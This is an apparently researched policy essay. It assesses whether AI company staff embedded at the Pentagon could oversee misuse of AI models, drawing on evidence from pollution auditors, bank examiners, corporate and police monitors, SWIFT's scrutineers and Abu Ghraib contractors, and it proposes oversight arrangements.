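Sympathy with the mission probably affects her more than it affects most monitors. People who take cleared work at a military headquarters tend to believe in what the military does, especially if they used to work there. She may still be furious with an analyst who uses a military system to find a former husband. Sympathy is more dangerous when the misuse seems to serve the mission, for example when officers sincerely believe that the protesters threaten a base.

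### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have tested the effect of pay much more rigorously than the effects of other factors. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants in the state with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit. A private firm audited each plant in the experiment, visiting for about a day in each of three seasons to measure what came out of the pipes and chimneys. The plant chose the auditor and paid for the report.

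Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though the existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

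The sample consisted of all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private audit. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
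- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

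| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as compliant, compared with the colleges, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the drop wasn't because more honest firms had signed up for the better-paid work.

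Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator imposed its most severe measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in under 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where it was more than ten times the limit.

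The pollution estimate is less secure than the honesty estimate. A few plants with extremely high readings account for much of it, and when the researchers capped those readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers doubted that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and keep inventing readings.

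OpenAI is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system, since the Pentagon chose it, pays it and could replace it with a company that looks less closely. The experiment gives good reason to expect lenient reports under such an arrangement, even from decent people. It also suggests that the problem can be reduced, because the same firms reported much more honestly when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

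Other parts of the result are harder to transfer. Pollution can be measured, so an engineer from a college can sample the same chimney again and compare the numbers. A second reviewer could check that the embedded engineer had read the flagged requests and recorded them correctly, but not why an analyst wanted a list of addresses. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise the plants, and in the year before the experiment about one in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports by embedded staff would have no comparable effect unless they reached someone who could penalise the agency.

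### Bank examiners in New York

Gujarat's auditors spent only a few days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded engineer might spend every working day with the people she watches. Bank examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York are a closer match, because the New York Fed has stationed teams of them inside some of the largest American banks it supervises. The New York Fed pays the examiners' salaries, so if they became too deferential, direct payment by the banks was not the cause.

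After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to study what had gone wrong, according to CU Times (2014). Beim interviewed dozens of employees and finished his report in 2009, on the understanding that it would stay secret. He concluded that the New York Fed's own culture was the biggest obstacle to good supervision, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014). Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers decided by consensus and weakened findings through layers of vetting, and gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks, according to Common Dreams (2014).

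One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Others blamed deference to the banks on a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the relationship managers, the officials who dealt with each bank. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who weren't afraid to speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and worked on the team examining Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, and denied that her findings were the reason.

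Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public in September 2014. In one, a senior examiner described a Goldman deal with a Spanish bank as "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily a criticism, because the team didn't want to discourage it from disclosing such things in future. This shows how relying on the host for information can affect an overseer. The colleague may have been right that Goldman would become less open, but keeping it open would have meant going easier on it.

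The recordings led to a Senate hearing that November. The opening statement included a complaint that it seemed to be "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*). Hockett (2014), who had recently worked with the New York Fed's legal department, told the senators that the revelations pointed to possible shortcomings in carrying out the experts' advice, including Beim's.

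Neither source shows how common capture was. Beim had interviews from a single institution and nothing to compare them with. Segarra was one side of an employment dispute, and journalists chose which parts of her recordings to broadcast. But they agree that an overseer's own organisation can weaken a finding. An embedded engineer's concern would have to pass through her manager, OpenAI's lawyers and the executives responsible for the Pentagon account, and each could reasonably ask her to tone it down.

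A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in April 2014. The law she relied on protected people who reported a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the supervisory guidance she had invoked was only advisory. An engineer who reported a breach of OpenAI's contract that broke no law could face the same problem.

### Do companies reoffend less with a monitor?

For years the Justice Department couldn't say whether monitors worked, or even how many settlements it had made. In 2008 it gave Congress 76 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from the preceding five years or so, but GAO later found there had been 99. The department had no measure of whether the agreements reformed companies, and agreed to develop one when GAO recommended it.

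The obvious measure is whether a company breaks the law again, but officials and companies told GAO that this is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a company with a monitor for market manipulation has reoffended if it later pays a bribe, or whether one employee's crime should count against a multinational that had forbidden it. Justice Department officials also said they didn't have the resources to follow companies over the long term once an agreement ended.

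Comparing companies with and without monitors is also misleading, because prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. Gallo and colleagues found that companies were more likely to get a monitor if their offences were more severe, and less likely if they had reported themselves or had more independent directors. If monitored companies went on to commit more offences than others, that might only be because prosecutors had given monitors to the worst offenders. Bias can also make monitors look more effective than they are, because companies settle when their conduct has been unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway.

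Gallo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at changes over time. They collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that companies listed on American stock markets made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. They counted each company's violations of many kinds of law, from bribery to pollution, and compared how the counts changed in companies with and without a monitor. The two groups did not differ significantly before the agreements.

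While the monitor was on site, monitored companies committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than the others. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the whole period, so this amounts to about 8 to 12 fewer. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. The researchers also looked for changes in culture in executives' unscripted answers on investor calls. The executives' language about ethics and compliance improved during the monitorship, but this improvement didn't last either.

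Regulators might record fewer violations at monitored companies because they scrutinise them less. The researchers tested this using Environmental Protection Agency inspections and found no sign that the agency inspected monitored companies less. They also got similar results when they matched companies on the terms of their agreements. These checks make the finding fairly convincing, but they can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups. The study also covers only listed companies and counts only violations that came to light.

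Besides the benefits, the researchers found a lasting fall in innovation, as measured by patents, and estimated the direct cost of a monitor at about 2 per cent of a company's net income. Improvements in ethics and compliance lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. This slightly weakens the case for preventing capture by rotating overseers quickly, because a long stay gives a monitor time to understand a company as well as to befriend it.

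Martinez, who has studied monitors for many years, reads the evidence similarly in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). She argues that many scandals grow out of a company's culture, so new procedures alone won't prevent the next one. She also thinks too many monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even where the failure was in engineering or finance. AI companies have an advantage here because their staff understand the model better than a former prosecutor would, but they might still need help understanding the culture of a military headquarters.

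Secrecy makes it harder to study whether monitors stay independent and change behaviour. Martinez told Duke Law that there is a "norm of secrecy" around monitors' work, and that the public often learns almost nothing when a monitorship ends. HSBC's sealed report is typical. Volkswagen was an exception because the criminal settlement over its diesel emissions scandal required it to publish the monitor's reports.

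She proposes that every monitor write a short public report at the end, explaining what the monitor and the company did and why anyone should trust the company now. She opposes releasing the full reports because she expects monitors would then write less down and brief officials orally instead. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships* goes further and argues for judging monitors by whether employees' behaviour measurably changes in a way likely to last after the monitor leaves.

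The simplest result, that organisations behave better while someone is watching, probably transfers best to AI deployments. An analyst who knows that a vendor engineer may read the logs could well decide against looking up a former husband. Officials carrying out an order from their leaders would have less to fear from the engineer. The effect also fades, so any restraint she had produced might disappear once the agency ended her access.

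Researchers couldn't easily repeat the study at the Pentagon. Gallo and colleagues could count violations because regulators record them and many are public. No public body counts misuses of AI models on classified networks, so it would be hard to prove that a programme of embedded staff worked, even if it did.

### Police departments under court monitors

Court-appointed police monitors provide the most relevant evidence in one respect, because they oversee government employees who carry weapons and have legal powers over the public. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to investigate and sue police departments for a pattern of misconduct. By 2017 it had investigated 69 agencies and reached settlements with 40. Half of the settlements were consent decrees, which a judge can enforce. The judge often appoints a team of monitors to report on whether the department is carrying out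 the decree.

Goh (2020) examined whether this reduced the number of people killed by police. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from news reports, public records and volunteers' research. The study covered more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had some form of federal intervention.

| Federal intervention | Change in deaths |
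|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
| Letter recommending changes, with no legal force | 85% more |

Taken at face value, this strongly supports using monitors. Decrees with a monitor came with far fewer deaths, while similar decrees that nobody checked made no detectable difference. Goh suggests that departments may have seen the letters as a mild punishment and carried on as before.

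The estimates are less reliable than they look. They cover only 36 departments spread over four kinds of intervention, so a few cities could have a large influence on each figure, and a real improvement in a small group can fail to show up as a significant change. Monitors also weren't assigned at random. The Justice Department usually investigates after a high-profile use of force, when a police department may be at its worst, so deaths might have fallen somewhat anyway. Goh's explanation for the 85 per cent increase would account for deaths staying the same, but not really for their nearly doubling. If that figure partly reflects chance or differences between departments, the other estimates could too, including the 29 per cent figure.

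Results in individual cities are mixed. Chicago's police came under a consent decree with an independent monitor in 2019. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or public opinion of the department, and some evidence that the process leading up to the decree had made crime worse. The Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank that has often criticised such decrees, and the reform was still under way when it made this assessment. Still, the finding about conduct is a fair challenge to the expectation that a monitor will produce quick results.

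New York City's jails on Rikers Island have been under a consent decree since 2015, but civil rights violations continued there for years, according to Vera Institute's *Everything You Need to Know about Consent Decrees*. The monitors reported the problems in detail, but the city failed to fix them. The judge, who had powers beyond monitoring, held the city's Department of Correction in contempt. In May 2025 she decided to put an outside manager, answerable to her, in charge of much of the reform.

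Embedded vendor staff have no such judge to back them. Under principles the Department of Justice adopted during the Biden administration, a police monitor must also answer to the parties and the public, whereas OpenAI's engineer answers to her employer.

Police monitorships also depend on one government being willing to take another to court. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped its support for decrees it had negotiated with Louisville and Minneapolis under the previous administration. The usual plaintiff in these cases is the federal government, which at the Pentagon would be the party being monitored.

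Some of the police evidence still applies. It suggests that written limits may do little when nobody checks them, which is a reason to want people on site as well as clauses in a contract. But police killings are unusually easy for outsiders to count, since each leaves a body and often a news story, whereas the protesters in the invented case would never know that anyone had searched for them. Goh could also compare decrees with and without monitors, but had no data on monitors without a decree, which is roughly what embedded vendor staff would be.

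## Has company staff ever overseen a government's use of what the company supplied?

For about two decades, employees of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, have monitored US government analysts' searches of its data. These employees, known as scrutineers, work in offices at the US Treasury Department. They check that each search has a reason connected with terrorism, and they have the power to stop searches. They are the closest known precedent for the role that OpenAI describes for its cleared staff at the Pentagon.

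### What the Treasury took after 2001

Banks use SWIFT messages to arrange payments, so a message typically contains the names of the payer and the payee. In 2001 SWIFT kept a copy of every message for 124 days at each of two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so even a payment from Brussels to Milan was recorded at the US centre.

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury began demanding these records for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It sent administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without asking a judge, to SWIFT's American centre, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (2007). SWIFT gave the Treasury copies of messages in bulk, at first everything from a given period and later only messages from certain dates and countries.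 The Treasury kept the copies in a separate system and searched them itself for suspects' names and accounts.

SWIFT had some room to bargain, although it describes the subpoenas as compulsory. The New York Times, which helped expose the programme on 23 June 2006, reported that by 2003 SWIFT's executives were worried about their legal liability and were considering pulling out. They stayed after senior officials intervened, including Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In return, the government accepted new controls, under which SWIFT could station its own staff alongside the analysts.

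### How a scrutineer checked a search

Before running a search, an analyst had to explain how the target was connected to a terrorism investigation, according to a 2006 commentary on FindLaw. SWIFT's representatives could read searches as they happened and block any that concerned them. The system also logged the reason for each search so that auditors could examine it later, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP)*.

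In the invented case, the Pentagon analyst never has to explain why she wants the phones near the street corner. Under SWIFT's rules, she would have to write a reason before the search ran. If she wrote that she was looking for people at a demonstration, the scrutineer would block the search. If she wrote that someone had been scouting a base, he could ask which base and what evidence she had. She could still lie, but an auditor could compare her recorded reason with the case file, which is a real deterrent to a rogue user. A Treasury official told The New York Times that the programme had removed one person for an inappropriate search, though he didn't say whether a scrutineer had caught it.

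A written reason is less useful when the agency's leaders want the search. They can give the analyst an approved explanation and supporting documents. A scrutineer can then object only if the explanation, taken at face value, falls outside the rules.

### The 2010 agreement

At the end of 2009, SWIFT changed its network and stopped copying certain European messages to its American servers. The Treasury could no longer get them by subpoena, so the United States needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected the first version but accepted a revised one in July 2010, which took effect on 1 August.

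The agreement gave the scrutineers' powers a basis in international law. Article 5 allows only searches with a link to terrorism or its financing, and requires analysts to keep them narrow. Article 12 lets independent overseers review every search in real time or afterwards, ask for more justification, and block any search that appears to break Article 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints one of these overseers, but the US government, whose searches are under review, must agree to the person and grant a clearance.

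Another check comes before the data leaves SWIFT. Under Article 4, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which verifies that the request covers no more data than necessary. SWIFT must then comply with the request.

Article 13 provides for regular joint reviews by European and American officials. The sixth review, which appears to be the latest made public, is the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). It covers December 2018 to November 2021.

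| Searches in the 36 months | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made by analysts | 29,807 | 100% |
| Checked by overseers | 29,807 | 100% |
| Queried | 697 | 2.3% |
| Blocked | 114 | 0.4% |

Overseers checked most searches as they happened and all of them within one working day. The Treasury passed on no results until the overseers had finished. Searches averaged 828 a month, down from 1,115 in the previous review, partly because of the pandemic. There were three full-time overseers from SWIFT and one from the European Commission at the time, so each had to check about ten searches per working day, which leaves time to read the reason for each search and ask about it.

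These figures show that company staff can hold real power inside a secret government programme and use it regularly, but not that the staff caught serious misuse. The overseers blocked the 114 searches because the search terms were too broad, and the Treasury offers analysts training to help them write narrower ones. Analysts also have reason to want narrower searches, since broad ones return too many irrelevant payments. The figures are what one would expect if the overseers mostly corrected careless work by people who shared their aim. They would look much the same if the overseers' presence had deterred the worst searches, because nobody records a search that an analyst decides not to try.

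The overseers also depend on their hosts in small ways. When their workspace flooded, they needed another, which was ready in less than a day. Since 2013 the EU's overseer has been able to attend quarterly briefings on how terrorists move money. Overseers need that knowledge to recognise an implausible reason, but they learn it largely from the people whose reasons they are judging.

### Criticisms of the programme

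The programme stayed secret for almost five years, until newspapers exposed it. The Belgian privacy commission concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken rules on storing data and failed to inform its clients and the Belgian authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*. SWIFT replied that it had sent only a "limited subset" of its data and had done its best to respect European privacy principles. The company argued in *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission* that governments must define the boundary between security and privacy.

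The commission reversed itself in December 2008 and found that SWIFT complied with Belgian law, according to Swift's *Information about Compliance*. Two months later, the European Commission confirmed that the Treasury had kept its promised safeguards, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. The U.S. Treasury Department says the central banks that oversee SWIFT had known about the programme.

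The scrutineers checked individual searches. Even if they had done this perfectly, they would not have answered the Belgian complaint, which was largely about whether SWIFT could lawfully give a foreign government so many of its customers' records in secret. OpenAI's staff could miss a similar problem if they checked each request to a model but had no say in which datasets the Pentagon connected to it.

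Another criticism concerned the programme's outside auditor, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Privacy International and the American Civil Liberties Union objected in 2006 that the firm earned much of its income from the US government and employed former intelligence chiefs. One of them, Mike McConnell, left in 2007 to become director of national intelligence. The Treasury replied that regular independent audits had confirmed its compliance, but the critics were disputing that the auditor was independent. There is no public evidence that Booz Allen hid anything, but a firm with so many government contracts faced an obvious risk of capture. The EU's overseer answered the objection better because the European Commission chose that person.

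#### Europol's approval of data requests

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a group of national data protection authorities, examined how Europol had approved the first requests under the 2010 agreement. It reported in March 2011 that the written requests were almost identical and too vague to judge whether they were broader than necessary. Treasury officials had given some Europol staff further information orally, on condition that they took no notes. Europol had approved every request, but the inspectors couldn't check whether the approvals were justified because nobody had written down the reasons.

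Statewatch's *EU-USA* quotes the supervisory body's later description of the programme as involving a "massive, regular, data transfer". The body saw a "clear tension" between narrowing the requests and running a programme that depended on a large stock of data. An official summary published by the European Parliament called for the body to coordinate future inspections with Europol and the European Commission, partly to avoid "misleading public statements".

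The paperwork seems to have improved. The European Commission reported in 2022 that the supporting documents had become more detailed, often because Europol had asked for more. During the three years under review, Europol checked 33 requests, taking an average of two days for each, and never needed further information from the Treasury. The Treasury also dropped two types of message that had produced few useful leads.

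Europol still has a conflict of interest that better documents can't remove. Almost half the leads from the programme's searches go to Europol, and it made or forwarded all 508 European requests for searches during the period. If it refused a data request, it would cut off a source that its own investigators use.

#### What the joint reviews could test

The second joint review, by the European Commission (2012), did not check the system's log files. The 2022 team could see all the logs and chose 20 searches at random for closer study, although the Treasury withheld some details of those searches because of continuing investigations. The team found no breaches, but a sample that small could miss a fairly common problem. If one search in ten had broken the rules, 20 random searches would still have included no breaches about 12% of the time. The Treasury also read the report before publication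 to identify classified information, though the European team wrote that secrecy had not hampered its work.

A more basic limit was that the scrutineers could see only what analysts did with the Treasury's copy of the SWIFT data. In 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks alleged that the NSA had been getting SWIFT data by other means, and the scrutineers couldn't have determined whether that was true. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the European Commission accepted written American assurances and found no evidence of a breach. An OpenAI engineer's view is similarly limited if an analyst can switch to another company's model.

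### Why the scrutineers' task was manageable

SWIFT's staff could do this job because the programme was narrow. The table compares that programme with a general-purpose model on a classified network, under the contract terms that are public.

| Feature | SWIFT data at the Treasury | General-purpose model at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What staff must watch | One database, with no connection to any other | A model that can work with many databases and programs |
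| Permitted purpose | Terrorism and its financing | Any lawful use, with a few exceptions at some companies |
| Reason for each use | The analyst must enter one before searching | No known requirement |
| Timing of review | Before the Treasury shares any results | The user normally gets the answer at once |
| Power to block | Any search that appears to break Article 5 | OpenAI controls its classifiers. Staff powers are unknown |
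| Supplier's hold over the customer | The Treasury needs new messages from SWIFT every month | Strong if the vendor runs the service, weak if rivals' models can do the work |

A scrutineer who watches every search of a single database sees every use of it, though not necessarily what happens to the results afterwards. An AI model might summarise a report for one analyst and write a targeting program for another, and that program can then run without the model. The scrutineer also knows what the data is, while an engineer watching a model may not know whether a table of phone locations came from a broker or a wiretap.

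The scrutineer checks only whether a search serves the one permitted purpose. Most uses fail that test, including searches connected with tax evasion, a divorce or a protest, even if they would be lawful elsewhere. An "any lawful use" contract allows most uses, so the engineer must spot the few that its exceptions prohibit.

Even a single permitted purpose can be broadened. By December 2025 the Trump administration had designated 15 criminal groups in the Western Hemisphere as terrorist organisations, according to the U.S. Treasury Department (2026). *Navigating New Compliance Challenges for Financial Institutions and Payment Processors*, a 2025 note from the law firm Blank Rome, predicts a "pivotal role" for the tracking programme in enforcing sanctions on drug cartels. The Treasury does not appear to have confirmed this. The 2010 agreement has its own definition of terrorism, so an American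 designation alone shouldn't decide what analysts may search for in European data. But if the overseers accepted the broader meaning of terrorism, they could approve every cartel search and still report full compliance.

**A written reason for each search.** Software could also require a Pentagon analyst to enter a reason for each request to a model. With hundreds of searches a month, analysts can write a meaningful sentence each time and somebody can read it. But one user may send a model hundreds of requests in a day, and an agent may generate many more on its own. People who had to explain each one would soon paste in the same words.

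SWIFT had limited power to withhold data from the US Treasury. It could have fought the subpoenas in court but had no general right to ignore them, and the company acknowledges that requests under the 2010 agreement are legally binding. It could still make things difficult for the Treasury, which in 2003 wanted a steady supply of messages that no other company could supply. Officials also had good reason to avoid a court case that would expose the programme. In 2009 SWIFT moved its European data out of reach of American subpoenas altogether.

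SWIFT also had less to lose by annoying the Treasury than an AI vendor such as OpenAI has by annoying the Pentagon, because the Pentagon is the vendor's customer. SWIFT's income comes from banks, which want their payments kept confidential, so strict scrutineers were good for its business.

After 2010 the scrutineers also had the backing of the EU, which could have suspended the agreement and stopped the supply of European data if the Treasury had removed them. No outside government has comparable leverage over the Pentagon's use of an American company's model.

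### Contractors at Abu Ghraib

At Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, contractors had full-time access to a military operation in which soldiers were committing serious crimes. The US Army was short of interrogators and interpreters after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so CACI supplied interrogators and Titan supplied interpreters. They joined military intelligence teams and worked with soldiers every day. The Army hired CACI's interrogators through an existing information technology contract that the Interior Department administered.

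In late 2003, guards at Abu Ghraib prison beat prisoners, stripped them and photographed them in humiliating positions. Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated the military police there, reported in March 2004 that a CACI interrogator had told guards to "set conditions" for interrogations and knew that this meant physical abuse. The interrogator denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged him. Taguba also complained that civilian contractors wandered around the detainee area with too little supervision. One interpreter told investigators that guards had shackled naked prisoners and stacked them on top of one another.

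Major General George Fay then investigated the military intelligence brigade. His report, published in August 2004, implicated 27 of its personnel, including contractors, in abusing prisoners, encouraging abuse or breaking the interrogation rules. It faulted others, also including contractors, for failing to report abuse they knew about. About 35% of the contract interrogators had no formal military training in interrogation. The rules had changed several times in autumn 2003, so even a conscientious contractor could have been unsure which methods the Army allowed.

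The criminal investigation began after Joseph Darby, a soldier in the military police, gave investigators a disc of photographs in January 2004. Some contractors gave useful evidence once investigators questioned them, but they had not raised the alarm in time, even though they were there every day and had a far clearer view of the abuse than any AI engineer would have of a search.

The comparison with OpenAI's engineers has limits. Nobody had hired these contractors to watch the Army, and some allegedly took part in the abuse. An engineer who maintains a model is further from any harm, and OpenAI at least presents its staff as a safeguard. The working relationship is the more useful parallel. Blocking a search was part of the job SWIFT gave its scrutineers, but an interrogator who objected to the methods around him was obstructing the work his company had sold. The support role in OpenAI's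 contract puts its engineers closer to the interrogator's position.

#### The lawsuit against CACI

Three former Abu Ghraib prisoners sued CACI in 2008. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them, says in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that the case survived more than 25 motions to dismiss before a Virginia jury awarded each man $14 million in November 2024. The jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and for cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In a statement reposted in Isenberg's *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers add that military investigators had concluded that CACI employees conspired with soldiers to "soften up" prisoners.

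An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June the Supreme Court narrowed the Alien Tort Statute, the law that let the men sue in an American court for violations of international law. The appeals court then threw out the verdict on 28 August, as Common Dreams reported in *After Supreme Court Ruling, 4th Circuit Tosses Verdict Against US Company* (2026). The reversal therefore concerned whether the men could use that law, and did not clear CACI of the jury's factual findings. On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

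CACI denied responsibility, arguing that the military had controlled its interrogators. A jury in an earlier trial had struggled with that question and failed to agree on a verdict. In 2009 a different federal appeals court had dismissed similar claims against both CACI and Titan, holding that people generally can't bring such claims over a contractor's part in combat activities when the military keeps command. An AI company that followed the same reasoning would have a legal incentive to leave its engineers under the Pentagon's direction, because taking responsibility for checking how the military used its model could weaken that defence.

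## What arrangement would work better?

SWIFT's scrutineers could block a search because checking searches was their whole job. An AI company that wanted its staff to do the same at the Pentagon would first have to divide the work between two groups. One would install the model and help people use it. The other, with no support duties, would check that the Pentagon's use stayed within the law and the contract.

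The company would then be paying for staff who bring in no business, and new recruits could wait months for a top secret clearance. The Pentagon would probably object that it was admitting more outsiders to secret work without getting more work done. The split would also cut the overseers off from what support engineers learn by working beside the analysts, so the contract should require those engineers to report any concerns to the overseers.

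### Seeing a use and recognising misuse

The overseers would need complete logs, including records of what happens outside the model. A useful clause would cover requests, answers, attached files, the programs the model wrote, and what those programs did in the Pentagon's databases. It would require the Pentagon and its hosts to keep these records for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and to let overseers read them without asking permission from the section they are checking.

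The logs would be cheap to store, but they would be valuable to a foreign spy because they would show what the military worries about and where it plans to strike, so the Pentagon's objection about leaks is strong. Keeping the logs on the classified network, preventing overseers from copying them and recording what each overseer opens would reduce the risk but not remove it. The Pentagon might also want better records. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether it can get enough data on vendors' proprietary systems to monitor how they perform. A clause that also gave the Pentagon access to the vendor's records would offer it something in return for opening its own.

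Overseers also need to know why someone ran a search, so sensitive tasks should have a recorded legal basis. Nobody could write or read one for every request. Warren notes that, according to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million of its employees generated tens of millions of prompts in five months. Even 20 million prompts would average more than 130,000 a day. The overseers of the SWIFT searches each check about ten per working day, so at their pace, reviewing every prompt would take about 13,000 people.

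The rule would have to apply to a short list of tasks, most importantly connecting a model to data about people in the United States. Before the first query, an officer would record the source of the data, the purpose and the legal authority, and sign the entry. That record would cover every request in the task. Leaders could still supply a false purpose, but a named person would have signed it, and an inspector could later compare it with the case file.

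The Pentagon would object to any delay in combat. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. An outsider could not approve each target at that rate, about one every three minutes. But software can automatically record what data led to a target, and few battles depend on purchased data about Americans. In an emergency, the officer could fill in the record within a day. Most of the delay would affect routine work by staff and lawyers in the United States.

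Overseers would also need access to every compartment where officials used the model. The contract could guarantee this access for certain posts instead of named people. Because some programmes are secret even from suppliers, the Pentagon would have to give a full list of these compartments to someone outside them, such as an inspector general. Such wide access makes the objection about leaks even stronger. One team shared by the suppliers would be safer than three overseers from each of eight suppliers, which would give 24 people unusually wide knowledge.

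### Stopping a use and reporting it

A power to pause would be easier to accept if it applied to one task rather than the whole model. An overseer could suspend the task for up to 24 hours while a cleared reviewer outside the chain of command decided whether it could continue. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the task would resume. A commander could override the pause immediately to protect lives, but a record of the override would go automatically to the inspector general.

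The Pentagon would also worry about a supplier's leverage. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a similar worry about missile defence, where companies hoped to own a system and license its use. Critics feared the companies could then shut it off or restrict it for arbitrary reasons. A pause gives a supplier very little leverage if it covers one task, ends automatically and can be overridden by a commander. It could still do harm. If an overseer wrongly paused a search for people scouting a base and nobody overrode her, the scouts would have an extra day to work.

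The company would also need protection for using the pause, since the September appeals ruling might let the Pentagon treat the company as a supply-chain risk for doing so. A contract could call the pause part of the agreed service, but the defense secretary's power to designate a supplier comes from a statute, so Congress would have to write the exception.

Embedded staff could take complaints to a committee of two or three company directors with security clearances, and the contract would list hearing those complaints as part of the committee's work. The company would have to pay for a secure room and wait for the directors' clearances. The Pentagon would probably fear that the directors would leak what they learned or use it in negotiations. The contract could limit the committee to deciding whether to continue the company's own service and whether to refer a case to the inspector general,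 leaving military decisions to officials who answer to voters.

### Paying and protecting the overseers

Fixed terms would protect an overseer from removal by a section head who suddenly decided he no longer needed her. Three years, the length of many monitorships, would give her time to learn how a headquarters works, and a ban on renewal would limit capture. The Pentagon could still suspend her on security grounds, but the company could send a replacement immediately. Both sides would sometimes have to keep an incompetent overseer, and the Pentagon would object to keeping someone it distrusted.

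The embedded employee's pay shouldn't depend on the Pentagon account. The simplest rule would ban bonuses for winning or keeping the contract. A stronger version would copy the Gujarat experiment by paying her from a central fund, assigning her at random and having a second reviewer recheck some of her work. A fixed share of each classified AI contract could go into the fund. The Pentagon would object to the cost. A ban on later jobs with the agency or its contractors would also deter many people who already have clearances.

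Even then, OpenAI's executives would decide what the company did about her findings. And if an outside fund chose and paid her, she would hardly be vendor staff anymore.

### Four arrangements compared

The table rates four arrangements in the hardest case, where an agency's leaders have ordered the misuse and several companies' models are available. The third party would be a new team of engineers and lawyers with security clearances and a legal right to see every vendor's logs. It would report to an inspector general and to congressional committees. The ratings are judgements and assume the Pentagon has accepted each arrangement.

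| Arrangement | See | Recognise | Stop | Report | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff as now documented | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Court-appointed monitor | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
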